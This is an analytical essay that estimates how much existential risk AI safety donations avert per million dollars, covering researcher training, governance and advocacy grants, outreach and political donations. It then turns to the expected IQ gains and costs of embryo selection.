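The cheapest way to add an AI safety career is to train someone. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the training programme MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 and reported that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. The cost is therefore $51,000 per alumnus working in the field, or about 20 careers per million dollars. If each career averts 5.8 microdooms, a million dollars averts about 114, which is six times the level Sempere would enthusiastically fund.

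The cost has probably risen. For its winter 2027 programme, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month for 12 weeks and, for technical fellows, up to $16,000 a month of computing. A fellow who used the full allowance would cost about $62,000 before housing, meals and travel. Also, many fellows would have entered the field without MATS. If only 30% of the alumni's careers are due to the programme, the original cost of $51,000 rises to $170,000 per added career, and the effect falls to 34 microdooms per million dollars.

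Some evidence suggests that such programmes change careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports a 2023 survey of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Of the 329 respondents, 60% said that a programme or organisation funded by the grantmaker's team was one of the four biggest influences on their careers. Respondents named university groups most often, at 25%, while only 2% named MATS, which was then about two years old. But Coefficient Giving surveyed few people who had gone through a programme and then done something else, and those who named a programme as an important influence might have entered the field without it. The grantmaker believes this work is underrated but has no rigorous way of comparing it with direct research.

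The same team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, which allows a rough check from the other direction. Suppose its grants caused all of the field's growth, at McAleese's 21% a year. In a field of 3,000, that would be 630 new people at about $240,000 each, and a million dollars would avert 24 microdooms. This result doesn't depend on the field's size, because a larger field gains more people each year but each averts proportionally less risk. The estimate still overstates the grants' effect, since other funders also paid for training and some newcomers would have joined anyway.

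These costs leave out the salary. Employing a researcher for ten years at $150,000 a year, the top of Sempere's range, costs $1.5 million, and a million dollars then averts only 3.9 microdooms. Actual spending per person may be much higher. The figures in *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.8 billion of expected philanthropic funding in 2026, or $600,000 for each of 3,000 people. That includes computing and other overheads, but the 3,000 include staff paid by AI companies, so the amount per philanthropically funded researcher is higher. At $600,000 a year, a ten-year career costs $6 million.

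| What the donor pays for | Cost per career | Microdooms per $1M, 20 points achievable | Same, 1 point achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS place, all working alumni credited | $51,000 | 114 | 5.7 |
| MATS place, 30% credited | $170,000 | 34 | 1.7 |
| Capacity-building grants, all growth credited | $240,000 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Ten years' salary | $1.5M | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Ten years at 2026 funding per person | $6M | 1.0 | 0.05 |

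The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 100, although both use the same value for the career. Which row is more accurate depends on who pays the salary and how that money would otherwise have been used. If a nonprofit with a fixed budget hires a MATS graduate instead of another good applicant, the field gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. If an AI company creates a new post for the graduate, or a funder has unused salary money, the cost of training is close to the whole cost to philanthropy. Donors who give the trainer and the employer full credit for the same career and then add up the results count its value twice.

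A career is also an awkward unit if AI systems take over most safety research within a few years. A shorter career costs less in salary, so the lower rows of the table would change little. The training rows would show worse cost-effectiveness, because the donor would pay the same amount for fewer years of work.

### The Center for AI Safety's field-building models

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, avoided part of this problem by counting research instead of careers. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means keeping models reliable when they are given deliberately misleading inputs. A professor's year counts as ten and a PhD student's or engineer's as a tenth.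 Each year of delay reduces the value of research by 20%.

The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and then working for 58 years. Without discounting, each student contributes an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per million dollars. The full models also account for ability, relevance, productivity, delay and people leaving the profession.

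| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9M | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
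| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

A year of one scientist's work is worth 84 QARYs because the modellers assumed a person ten times as able as average, moving to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. If the scientist has only average ability, as in the parameter files that a reader checked, the baseline falls to 17 QARYs per million dollars, and the student group changes from slightly worse than hiring a scientist to about eight times better. Another reader asked what supported the ability figures for students, such as 1.1 for Atlas and 0.9 for the summer course. The modellers had already warned that most assumptions came second-hand after "a short moment of thought". They also note that plausible views about which topics are relevant could change a programme's result by three orders of magnitude.

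QARYs have no agreed value in microdooms. If a typical career contains ten QARYs and averts 5.8 microdooms, the student group averts about 80 microdooms per million dollars, close to the most generous MATS figure. But by the same conversion, $12 million spent on conference socials would remove 20 percentage points of existential risk. Nobody could organise that many useful socials, and a very good result for a $5,200 event is almost no guide to what the next million dollars would do. As with MATS, the programme costs also exclude the salaries that participants will need later.

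The models are more useful for ranking similar programmes. Adjusting for delay, productivity and dropout cuts the value of undergraduate stipends by a factor of about 50, but it cuts the value of the summer course by nearly the same factor, so their order doesn't change. The models don't help much in comparing these programmes with enhancement, which has a far longer delay than any of them.

### How much of the research lasts

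A commenter argued that the microdoom models overstate the value of research because most papers get very few citations, someone else would have done some of the work a little later, and the influence of most research fades quickly after publication.

The uneven distribution of citations suggests that a particular small grant will probably accomplish almost nothing, but it isn't a good reason to lower the expected value. In the Pareto model most people achieve little, and the mean is still 286 microdooms because a few people achieve a great deal. Replaceability does lower the expected value, and the 30% credit in the student's estimate is one attempt to account for it. How much fading matters depends on when the danger comes, because research on today's language models has to stay relevant only until someone builds the dangerous systems. The Center for AI Safety expects those systems to resemble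 current ones closely enough for much of the work to carry over, which seems more likely if they arrive soon.

Some research may also do harm. One commenter on the student's estimate believes that much past safety work sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. In reply, the student suggested a 90% chance that safety work lowers the risk and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected benefit is then 80% of what it would be if the work were certain to lower the risk.

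Applying both corrections to ten years of salary gives 3.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.9 microdooms per million dollars. The marginal version of Sempere's median is 0.5, and the student's corrected inputs give about 1.2 if each of the 3.6 years of work costs $150,000. One microdoom per million dollars is therefore a reasonable working figure for a marginal alignment grant, although all three estimates depend on guesses about what the field can achieve. Someone who accepts the other inputs but thinks alignment research could remove only one percentage point of risk would get about 0.05.

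### Whether money is still scarce

Some people in the field say it no longer lacks money. According to lukeprog, who works at Coefficient Giving, philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but there are too few grantmakers to find and check the projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

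The funding figures fit this account. Philanthropic funding is expected to more than triple, from about $550 million in 2025 to $1.8 billion in 2026, while the number of technical staff has been growing by only about a fifth each year. Some individual grants are now very large. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving gave $36 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, where McAleese had counted ten people two months earlier.

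The writer Scott Alexander, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wasn't convinced that money was so plentiful. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked why they still lacked it. lukeprog answered that some groups want a wider range of funders, some are waiting for Coefficient Giving to review them, and some could do useful work with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar for returns.

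This answer suggests that another million dollars given to Coefficient Giving may do little for now, but a donor who can judge projects personally could still achieve something. A group waiting in the queue may be as good as those already funded, and the donor can fund it this year. A group below the bar offers lower returns but may still be better than the alternatives. Smaller grants are also still common. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants averaged about $390,000 and Manifund's about $26,000, compared with about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving. Money is also more likely to be short in political advocacy, which many large funders avoid, than in technical research.

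Much more money for AI safety may be coming. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's November 2026 listing. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Pollard also cites an estimate that the value of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, but a twentieth of that $37 billion would roughly double the field's 2026 funding. If returns to money are logarithmic, the next dollar for alignment would then achieve half as much.

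## Estimating what a marginal governance grant achieves

The value of a governance grant is harder to estimate than that of an alignment grant because most of it comes from a few events, such as a legislature passing a safety law or a government halting a dangerous project. The available estimates run from about 0.1 to more than 20 microdooms per million dollars, and the highest comes from someone who was recommending the donation.

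### Why policy is harder to price

These events are rare, so funders get little feedback. GovAI, which does policy research and trains people for policy work, can count its outputs, but nobody knows how much they lowered the risk. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 74 people took part in its three-month fellowship that year, its research team grew from 11 to 17, and alumni of its programmes went on to the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. The director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American advocacy group, complained that funders never told him how many edited bills, press citations or meetings with officials $2 million should have bought.

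When a law does pass, many people can claim credit for it. New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest AI models to follow a safety plan and report incidents, needed a sponsor (Alex Bores), legislative leaders willing to hold a vote, a majority, and the governor's approval. Funders can therefore double-count a law by each claiming full credit for it, as they can with a person's career.

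A later government can also undo a policy success. Leicht's *The Flood* describes American executive orders on AI as "announced, delayed, inverted and then ignored". A rule with a 20% chance of repeal each year has about an even chance of lasting three years, so it may be gone by the time dangerous systems arrive.

### The 2024 grantmaking survey

One way round these problems is to ask experienced people what trade-offs they would make. Alexander (2024), in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, surveyed readers of his blog who had worked in alignment, especially in grantmaking. He received 61 responses and disqualified 11, mostly for failing a comprehension check. Respondents valued outcomes relative to one extra technical researcher, of typical rather than marginal quality, graduating from a programme like MATS. One of those outcomes was $1 million given to a smart grantmaker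 who shared their values, and the median answer implied that one researcher was worth $125,000.

The other median answers imply these exchange rates:

| Good | Worth in added researchers | Worth in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Typical policy person | 0.7 | $87,000 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| Good video explainer | 2 | $250,000 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| Extraordinary policy person | 15 | $1.9M |
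| 5-point improvement in a big company's safety policy | 20 | $2.5M |
| 5-point improvement in US AI policy | 65 | $8.1M |

In the last row, the centre of the range of likely US policies moves from the 50th to the 55th percentile of how good the respondent thinks those policies could be. Respondents valued this shift as much as 13 technical academics or 32.5 video explainers.

One reader called this "extremely implausibly bearish on public policy", pointing out that the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies, controls much of the supply of hardware and has a budget of $6 trillion. Alexander mostly agreed. His best counterargument was that the top AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million each and seemed fairly influential, so perhaps $8 million could improve policy that much. Another reader asked how the think tanks were influential. A third thought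 the question was too vague to argue about. After seeing the exact definition, this reader would still probably have chosen the video explainers, because policies at the 50th and 55th percentiles hardly differ.

The objection looks right if the other estimates in this area are roughly correct. At 5.8 microdooms per career, 65 researchers avert 377 microdooms. The political forecaster Eric Neyman thinks existential risk is about five percentage points lower if US decisions on AI are generally wise than if they are generally unwise. If that is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles, five percentiles are worth about 3,100 microdooms, eight times as much. Alexander compared respondents with policy experience to those with technical experience and found that their answers barely differed, but all the respondents read the same blog.

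The $8.1 million is also a valuation and not a price, since nobody was offering to sell the improvement.

### A model of powerful institutions

A more direct method is to estimate how much a funder could improve the institutions whose decisions matter most. One such model, which covers several kinds of existential risk, seemed to imply that spending $100 million a year for ten years could lower total existential risk by about one percentage point. That is 100 basis points per billion dollars, or 10 microdooms per million. A reader noticed that the spreadsheet covered a century and asked whether the plan was to spend $100 million a year on each of ten institutions for a hundred years. If so, the same reduction would cost $100 billion, which is 1 basis point per billion dollars, or 0.1 microdooms per million.

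One of the modellers replied that each estimate was for a single $100 million commitment to one institution, with effects counted over the next hundred years, so the higher figure was intended. But the model was meant to rank institutions, and the modeller advised taking the absolute numbers with a "super-extra-giant grain of salt". The reader still found the numbers optimistic.

The entry for the Executive Office of the US President suggests why. According to the reader, the programme halves the existential risk from that office, and 40% of this reduction would have happened anyway. The remaining reduction is 0.135 percentage points, or 13.5 microdooms per million dollars for a $100 million programme. It is hard to see how $100 million could lower the risk from an office this much for a century when its occupant can change every four years.

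### What a country should be willing to spend

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much of its income a country should spend on reducing AI risk. His value-of-life argument, that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an American, becomes a formula for s, the best share of income to spend:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the risk, v is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a risk of 1%, a life worth 180 years of consumption and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the country should spend nearly 2% of its income.

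In the full model, spending can reduce a 1% risk to no lower than 0.5%, and spending a whole year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, placing no value on future generations. Spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in 65% of them, but in 33% the best amount was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

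The baseline looks inconsistent. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years totals about 1.6 years of GDP, yet Jones values removing all the avoidable risk at only 0.6 years of GDP. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, although the general argument that governments spend too little could still be right. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about 160 times the philanthropic funding expected for AI safety in 2026.

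A donor can learn very little from Jones's model about what the next grant would achieve. Under the baseline assumptions, spending a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, averts 2,500 microdooms. That is roughly 0.0001 microdooms per million dollars, one ten-thousandth of the working figure of one per million for an alignment grant. Jones assumes how effective the spending is, drawing values from almost the whole range between useless and nearly perfect. The case for large total spending matters to a governance donor mainly because a grant that persuades a government to spend more could move far more money than it costs.

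### Advocacy or research

Some donors think governance money goes to the wrong people. An argument circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 that they should give less to research charities and more to political advocacy. American charities with 501(c)(3) status can accept tax-deductible donations, but they can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. Many foundations and donor-advised funds can't easily give to 501(c)(4) organisations, and some large funders worry about their reputations, which leaves individuals to fill the gap.

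Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity. The first 0.5% of income, $25,000, is not deductible. The other $975,000 saves tax at 35%, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. Gifts to advocacy are not deductible, so the same amount would put only $658,750 into advocacy, which would have to achieve about 1.5 times as much per dollar to be the better choice. Someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 gets no deduction at all, so the two cost that donor the same. State taxes can raise the threshold, and donating shares changes the calculation. A factor of 1.5 is small compared with the other uncertainties here, so tax should rarely decide between them.

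The case depends much more on neglect. The AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest 501(c)(4) focused on AI safety spent $310,000. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Michael Dickens considers policy and advocacy "much more neglected than technical research". *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (2025) calls for a "CAIP 2.0" that would speak frankly about catastrophic risks.

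But a ratio of 300 to 1 could also mean that a small donor has no chance of influencing policy. The forum argument cites a bill on chip exports that passed the Senate and then failed after Nvidia lobbied against it. This is good evidence that lobbying works for Nvidia, but it doesn't show that lobbying would work for a small donor. The shortage of advocates relative to researchers is also less extreme than the ratio of lobbying budgets. One estimate is that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. If returns are logarithmic and both kinds of work could achieve equally much, the next advocate would be worth three times as much as the next researcher.

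The post counted only three policy grants among the 158 grants that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025, but a commenter named five more. Another commenter pointed out that several advocacy groups are 501(c)(3) charities and also short of money. The author accepted that the difference between research and advocacy matters more than tax status.

### Outreach

Outreach is easier to measure because viewing is recorded. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) multiply the minutes people spend watching a channel by three factors: audience quality, how well the video conveys its message, and how far the evaluator agrees with it. They then divide by the cost, including the creator's unpaid time. Good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, a dollar buys about 8 unadjusted minutes of YouTube or Super Bowl advertising, or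 10 minutes of somebody's time at the average global wage.

These figures are averages over past spending, and they are sensitive to their inputs. Michaël Trazzi, one of the creators, replied that the estimate of his viewing time was too low by a factor of ten and that his costs were $8,000, not $24,000. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch accepted that some data might be wrong but defended the cost estimate because Trazzi had also worked for weeks without pay.

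There is no accepted rate for converting viewer-minutes into microdooms, but the effect of videos can be roughly estimated from the careers they inspire. Abramovitch estimated that the videos of Robert Miles, the best-known creator, had cost about $1 million over ten years, and three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of them. At 5.8 microdooms per career, that comes to 17 microdooms per million dollars, or 5 if the videos deserve 30% of the credit. There are probably other such people whom Abramovitch never met, but Miles was the first name everyone mentioned, and a new channel is unlikely to do as well. The cost also leaves out the salaries of the people he inspired.

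### Donations to candidates

The most explicit estimate for any governance donation is Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025). Bores was starting a campaign for Congress, and Neyman gave him a 20% chance of winning. He estimated a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes, and thought each additional vote would cost about $300. At that rate, raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point would cost $187,500. Neyman valued money given on the first day at 2.5 times money given in 2026, because early fundraising totals attract endorsements. He also reduced the estimated benefit by 10% in case donations provoked opponents to spend more. With both adjustments, the cost was about $85,000 per point, with a 50% interval of $40,000 to $170,000.

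To estimate the value of a win, Neyman multiplied four guesses:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002

The 0.05 is his five-point gap between wise and unwise US decisions. Congress accounts for 10% of what matters in those decisions, Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, and the final 2 accounts for what Bores might do in other offices, such as a cabinet post. A win would avert 200 microdooms, so raising his chance of winning by one percentage point averts 2, and the donation averts 23.5 microdooms per million dollars. The interval for the price gives a range of 12 to 50, which excludes any error in the 200.

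Another of Neyman's guesses provides a partial check. He expected that electing Bores would add about $50 million a year in funding for technical safety. Over a two-year term, at one microdoom per million dollars, that would avert 100 microdooms. Neyman prices a whole win at $8.5 million, so this benefit alone would be worth about 12 microdooms per million dollars. However, he expected the extra grants to be somewhat worse than those that existing funders make.

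In June 2026, Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that political committees that favour AI safety rules had spent $19 million supporting Bores, and that Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation, had spent $8 million against him. Bores had a 20% chance of winning, so his loss doesn't refute the forecast. Lasher's promise to pursue the same agenda on AI matters more, because Neyman's estimate of 200 microdooms depends on who would hold the seat if Bores didn't. If Lasher delivers half of what Bores would have, the donation was worth half as much.

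The race also shows how quickly returns can fall. At Neyman's price for 2026 money, $212,500 per percentage point, $19 million would have raised Bores's chances of winning by 89 points, which it clearly didn't. Even if it had raised them by 20 points, it would have averted only about 2 microdooms per million dollars. Direct donations may do better. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* explains that campaigns can spend them on whatever they need most. But the law limited each donor to $7,000, so a million dollars would have required at least 143 donors.

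This limit is one reason Jeff Kaufman now plans to make political giving his main form of charity (*Coming Around to Political Donations*, 2026). Most charitable money can't legally go to candidates, and rich donors face the same limits he does. He had earlier donated to Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate who lost despite about $13 million in support, and concluded that donors should check early whether voters like the candidate.

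The November 2026 elections were no more encouraging for large spenders. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI-related committees on both sides spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, and that most of the Republicans they backed lost. Even wins would be weak evidence that the spending worked, because such committees usually support incumbents, who tend to win anyway.

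### A range for governance grants

Neyman's first-day estimate is too high for a typical governance grant. Using the price of 2026 money lowers it from 23.5 to 9.4, and halving it to account for Lasher's similar agenda gives 4.7. Some governance work also does harm. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, believes that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic hadn't pushed for AI laws, and Alexander has worried that activism could lose alignment the goodwill of AI companies. Assuming a 10% chance that a grant does as much harm as it would otherwise do good, the same chance used for alignment, lowers the estimate to 3.8. A 25% chance would lower it to 2.4.

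In a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman guessed that some political donations are five times as effective as the best advocacy groups. If so, the groups' effectiveness is 4.7 microdooms per million dollars based on Neyman's original figure, or 0.8 based on the corrected one.

Another estimate starts with Neyman's "admittedly wild guess" that training programmes can produce an additional governance career for $500,000 to $1 million. If a typical policy person is worth 0.7 of a technical researcher, as in Alexander's survey, each career averts about 4 microdooms. Adding ten years of salary at $150,000 a year to the cost and making the same allowance for harm reduces the estimate to between 1.3 and 1.6 microdooms averted per million dollars.

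| Estimate | Higher figure, microdooms per $1M | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to Bores | 23.5 | 3.8 |
| Best advocacy groups | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| Governance careers | 8 | 1.3 |
| Institutions model | 10 | 0.1 |

A defensible range for a marginal governance grant is therefore about 0.1 to 10 microdooms per million dollars, with a working figure of two. This is twice the working figure for alignment, but the uncertainty is too large for the difference to mean much. A grant that helped cause a long pause in AI development could be worth much more, depending on the value of each year of delay.

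The weakest input is how much a success would improve what a government does. Neyman could estimate the price of a vote from past elections, but he had no comparable evidence for his guess that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. If the true figure were 0.2%, the corrected value of the donation would fall from 3.8 microdooms per million dollars to about 0.4.

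## Estimating the cost and size of an ability gain

An enhancement grant is hard to compare with an alignment or governance grant without estimating how much ability the enhancement grant would add and at what cost. Embryo selection is already on sale, and a short formula gives its expected gain. Stronger methods could add several times as much, but nobody has made them work in humans. Removing lead from children's surroundings or adding iodine to salt costs far less per IQ point than any of these, but this advantage matters less if the aim is to produce exceptional people.

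### The selection formula

A couple's embryos differ because each inherits a different random half of each parent's genome. If people choose partners at random, this shuffling accounts for half the genetic variance in the population. Siblings' polygenic scores therefore vary less than those of unrelated people, with a standard deviation smaller by a factor of √2. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so if r is the score's correlation with ability and i(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, the best-scoring of n embryos should beat the couple's average embryo by:

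gain = i(n) × r × 15 / √2

For ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54. A score that explains 16% of the variance in IQ has a correlation of 0.4, the square root of 0.16, so the gain is:

1.54 × 0.4 × 15 / 1.41 ≈ 6.5 IQ points

| Embryos | Score explains 9% | 16% | 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 11.4 |

The first column roughly describes the free public scores in *An Open-Source Repo for Embryo Selection, Validated on OpenSNP*, which correlate with intelligence at about 0.3. The last column is close to the upper limit for scores built from common genetic variants, which may account for about a third of the variance in intelligence. Going from 10 embryos to 20 adds 1.4 points, while raising the variance explained from 16% to 33% adds 2.9.

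### Twelve years of estimates

Published estimates of the gain differ mainly because they assume scores of different quality. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated a gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos, assuming a future score that could explain half the variance in IQ. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani and colleagues (2019) used the scores available at the time and estimated a gain of about 2.5 points. Raising the gain from 2.5 to 6.5 points with the same number of embryos would require a score that explains nearly seven times as much variance.

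Companies now say they have such scores. Herasight, an American embryo-testing company, has one that explains about 16% of the variance on a short reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British health database. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, whose author declares a conflict of interest, reports that Herasight expects a gain of 6 points from selecting among five embryos. Its competitor Nucleus Genomics released a new model in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that, in an evaluation of about 40,000 siblings, the model explained about 19% of the cognitive variation among siblings.

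Nucleus advertises a gap of 14.3 points between the best and worst of ten embryos. The best embryo's advantage over an average one is half that, 7.2 points. The formula gives 7.1 for a score that explains 19% of the variance, so Nucleus's arithmetic is fine, but the 19% itself is in doubt.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses the same kind of formula but puts the upper limit for the best of ten embryos at about 6 IQ points, which implies that even a perfect polygenic score would explain only about 14% of the variance within families. Measurement error may account for some of this disagreement. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, Herasight's score correlated at 0.355 with test results, which is 13% of the variance and below the paper's limit. But the UK Biobank test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different results. Correcting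 for that noise raises the correlation to about 0.45, or 20% of the variance, which is well above the limit.

The correction makes sense in principle, because parents care about a child's ability and not the result of one short test, but it assumes that the noise is random. Outsiders can't rebuild Herasight's score, because the company keeps part of its method secret.

### What to subtract

The expected gain is 6.5 points only if the best embryo becomes a child. Many transfers fail, and the couple then has to use the next-best embryo. If each embryo has a 50% chance of producing a birth, the expected gain from ten embryos falls by 27%, to 4.8 points. That is about the same as the expected gain from five embryos that were certain to produce a birth.

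Scores also predict less well within families. *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* explains that they pick up variants that have no effect in the child but are more common in certain social groups, or that influenced earlier generations. These variants help predict differences between families but are useless for choosing between siblings. For Herasight's score, the loss is about 12%, which lowers the gain to 4.2 points. Using the correlation corrected for test noise instead gives 5.3 points. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, mentions an outside analysis of Nucleus that found a gain of about 5 points. Four to five points is therefore a reasonable estimate for ten embryos.

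That range applies to couples of European ancestry, because most of the underlying data come from Europeans. Herasight's score keeps about 66% of its strength among African Americans and about 59% among East Asian Americans, though the second figure comes from only 136 people. The 4.2 points would fall to 2.8 for African Americans and 2.5 for East Asian Americans. The scores may also be weaker for children selected today, who will grow up in different conditions than UK Biobank's middle-aged volunteers did. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) points out that companies apply scores derived from people born two or more generations ago, and that the genetics of success at school depends on what school is like.

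The result for any one child is very uncertain. If siblings' IQs vary around the family average with a standard deviation of about 10.6, roughly a third of the children selected from ten embryos would still fall below that average. Karavani and colleagues tested this kind of selection on height, which is easier to predict than IQ, in 28 large families with grown children. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the tallest prediction was the tallest in seven families and shorter than the family average in five. In a family of ten, guessing would find the tallest child one time in ten, so seven out of 28 is consistent with a score that predicts height weakly.

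Parents may find this disappointing, but a donor who pays for hundreds of births cares only about the average. The same distinction matters for the ruling against Nucleus by the National Advertising Division (NAD), which polices American advertising. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the NAD found the company had overstated its accuracy for IQ and other traits. Nucleus is appealing. The NAD objected to the suggestion that Nucleus can tell which embryo will have the highest adult IQ, but an average gain of a few points doesn't require that ability.

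There is still no direct evidence of a gain, because nobody has followed selected children long enough to test them. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) announced that it wants clinics to use polygenic screening only in supervised research. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) rules out selection for nonmedical traits such as IQ. The evidence from actual embryos mostly concerns disease. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* examined breast cancer scores and found that choosing by score rather than by the usual visual grading typically moved the chosen embryo only 10 to 12 points up the score ranking.

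Selecting for IQ could also select for unwanted traits. A commenter on *New cause area* worried about introversion and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Benson-Tilsen replied that the main link he knows of is a weak correlation with autism, of about 0.2, and that other psychiatric conditions tend to be less common in people with higher IQ. IQ also has a known genetic correlation with anorexia. These risks should not change the estimate much for a gain of four or five points, but they would matter more at 60 points, where nobody has data.

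### What embryo selection costs

Nucleus charges about $6,000 for up to 20 embryos, on top of the cost of IVF. A couple who are having IVF anyway and have ten embryos would pay $1,100 to $1,400 per IQ point gained. Herasight may charge much more, judging by the title of a radio episode about it, *The $25,000 Embryo Audit*. At that price, a gain of 5.3 points would cost $4,700 per point.

Few couples fit this description. Porneso says embryo selection suits infertile couples poorly because it works best with ten or more viable embryos, and people who need IVF often produce far fewer. With five embryos and the same failure rate, the gain is only 2.5 to 3.1 points, and the cost rises to $1,900 to $2,400 per point. A cheaper test doesn't help much. Genomic Prediction, another company, charged $3,250 to test five embryos in 2025. Combined with a free public score that is 12% weaker within families,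 that test gives about 1.8 points at $1,800 each.

Fertile couples can produce more embryos, but the cost then includes IVF, at about $15,000 a cycle in the United States. One cycle and the Nucleus test cost $21,000, or $4,000 to $5,000 per IQ point if the couple gets ten embryos. If they need two cycles, the cost is $6,800 to $8,600 per point. A million dollars would therefore pay for at most 48 births and about 250 IQ points.

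These prices probably won't fall far. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* notes that the price of IVF has hardly changed in 25 years. The price of testing could drop a lot, since reading a genome cost about $100 million in 2000 and costs around $100 now. But even if testing were free, a donor who paid for one IVF cycle would still spend about $3,000 per point.

### Repeated selection and chromosome selection

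Embryo selection is limited by how few embryos a couple can produce. Lab-made eggs would remove that limit, but under the formula, more embryos alone would increase the gain only modestly. With a score that explains 16% of the variance in IQ, the best of a hundred embryos is expected to be 10.6 IQ points above the average embryo, compared with 6.5 for the best of ten.

Selecting embryos repeatedly would produce a larger gain. Scientists would choose the best embryo, grow stem cells from it, turn those cells into eggs or sperm, combine them with cells from another selected embryo and choose again. Each round would take months instead of a human generation. Shulman and Bostrom put the gain from five rounds of choosing the best of ten at up to 65 points, again assuming a score that explains half the variance. With a score that explains the current 16%, and with the 12% loss within families,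 five rounds would give about 29 points if every round worked as well as the first. Later rounds would probably do worse, because recombination separates the variants in the score from the ones that affect ability. Researchers have made eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells, but doing so with human stem cells is the main missing step.

Chromosome selection would get a large gain without repeated rounds. Each parent has two versions of 23 chromosomes and normally passes on a random mixture. If scientists could pick the better version each time, a rough calculation gives the gain. Spread the score's variance evenly over 46 chromosomes, and each has a standard deviation of 15 × 0.4 / √46, or 0.88 IQ points. The better of two is 0.56 standard deviations above average, or about 0.5 points. A child receives 46 chromosomes, so:

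46 × 0.5 = 23 points, or about 20 after the loss within families

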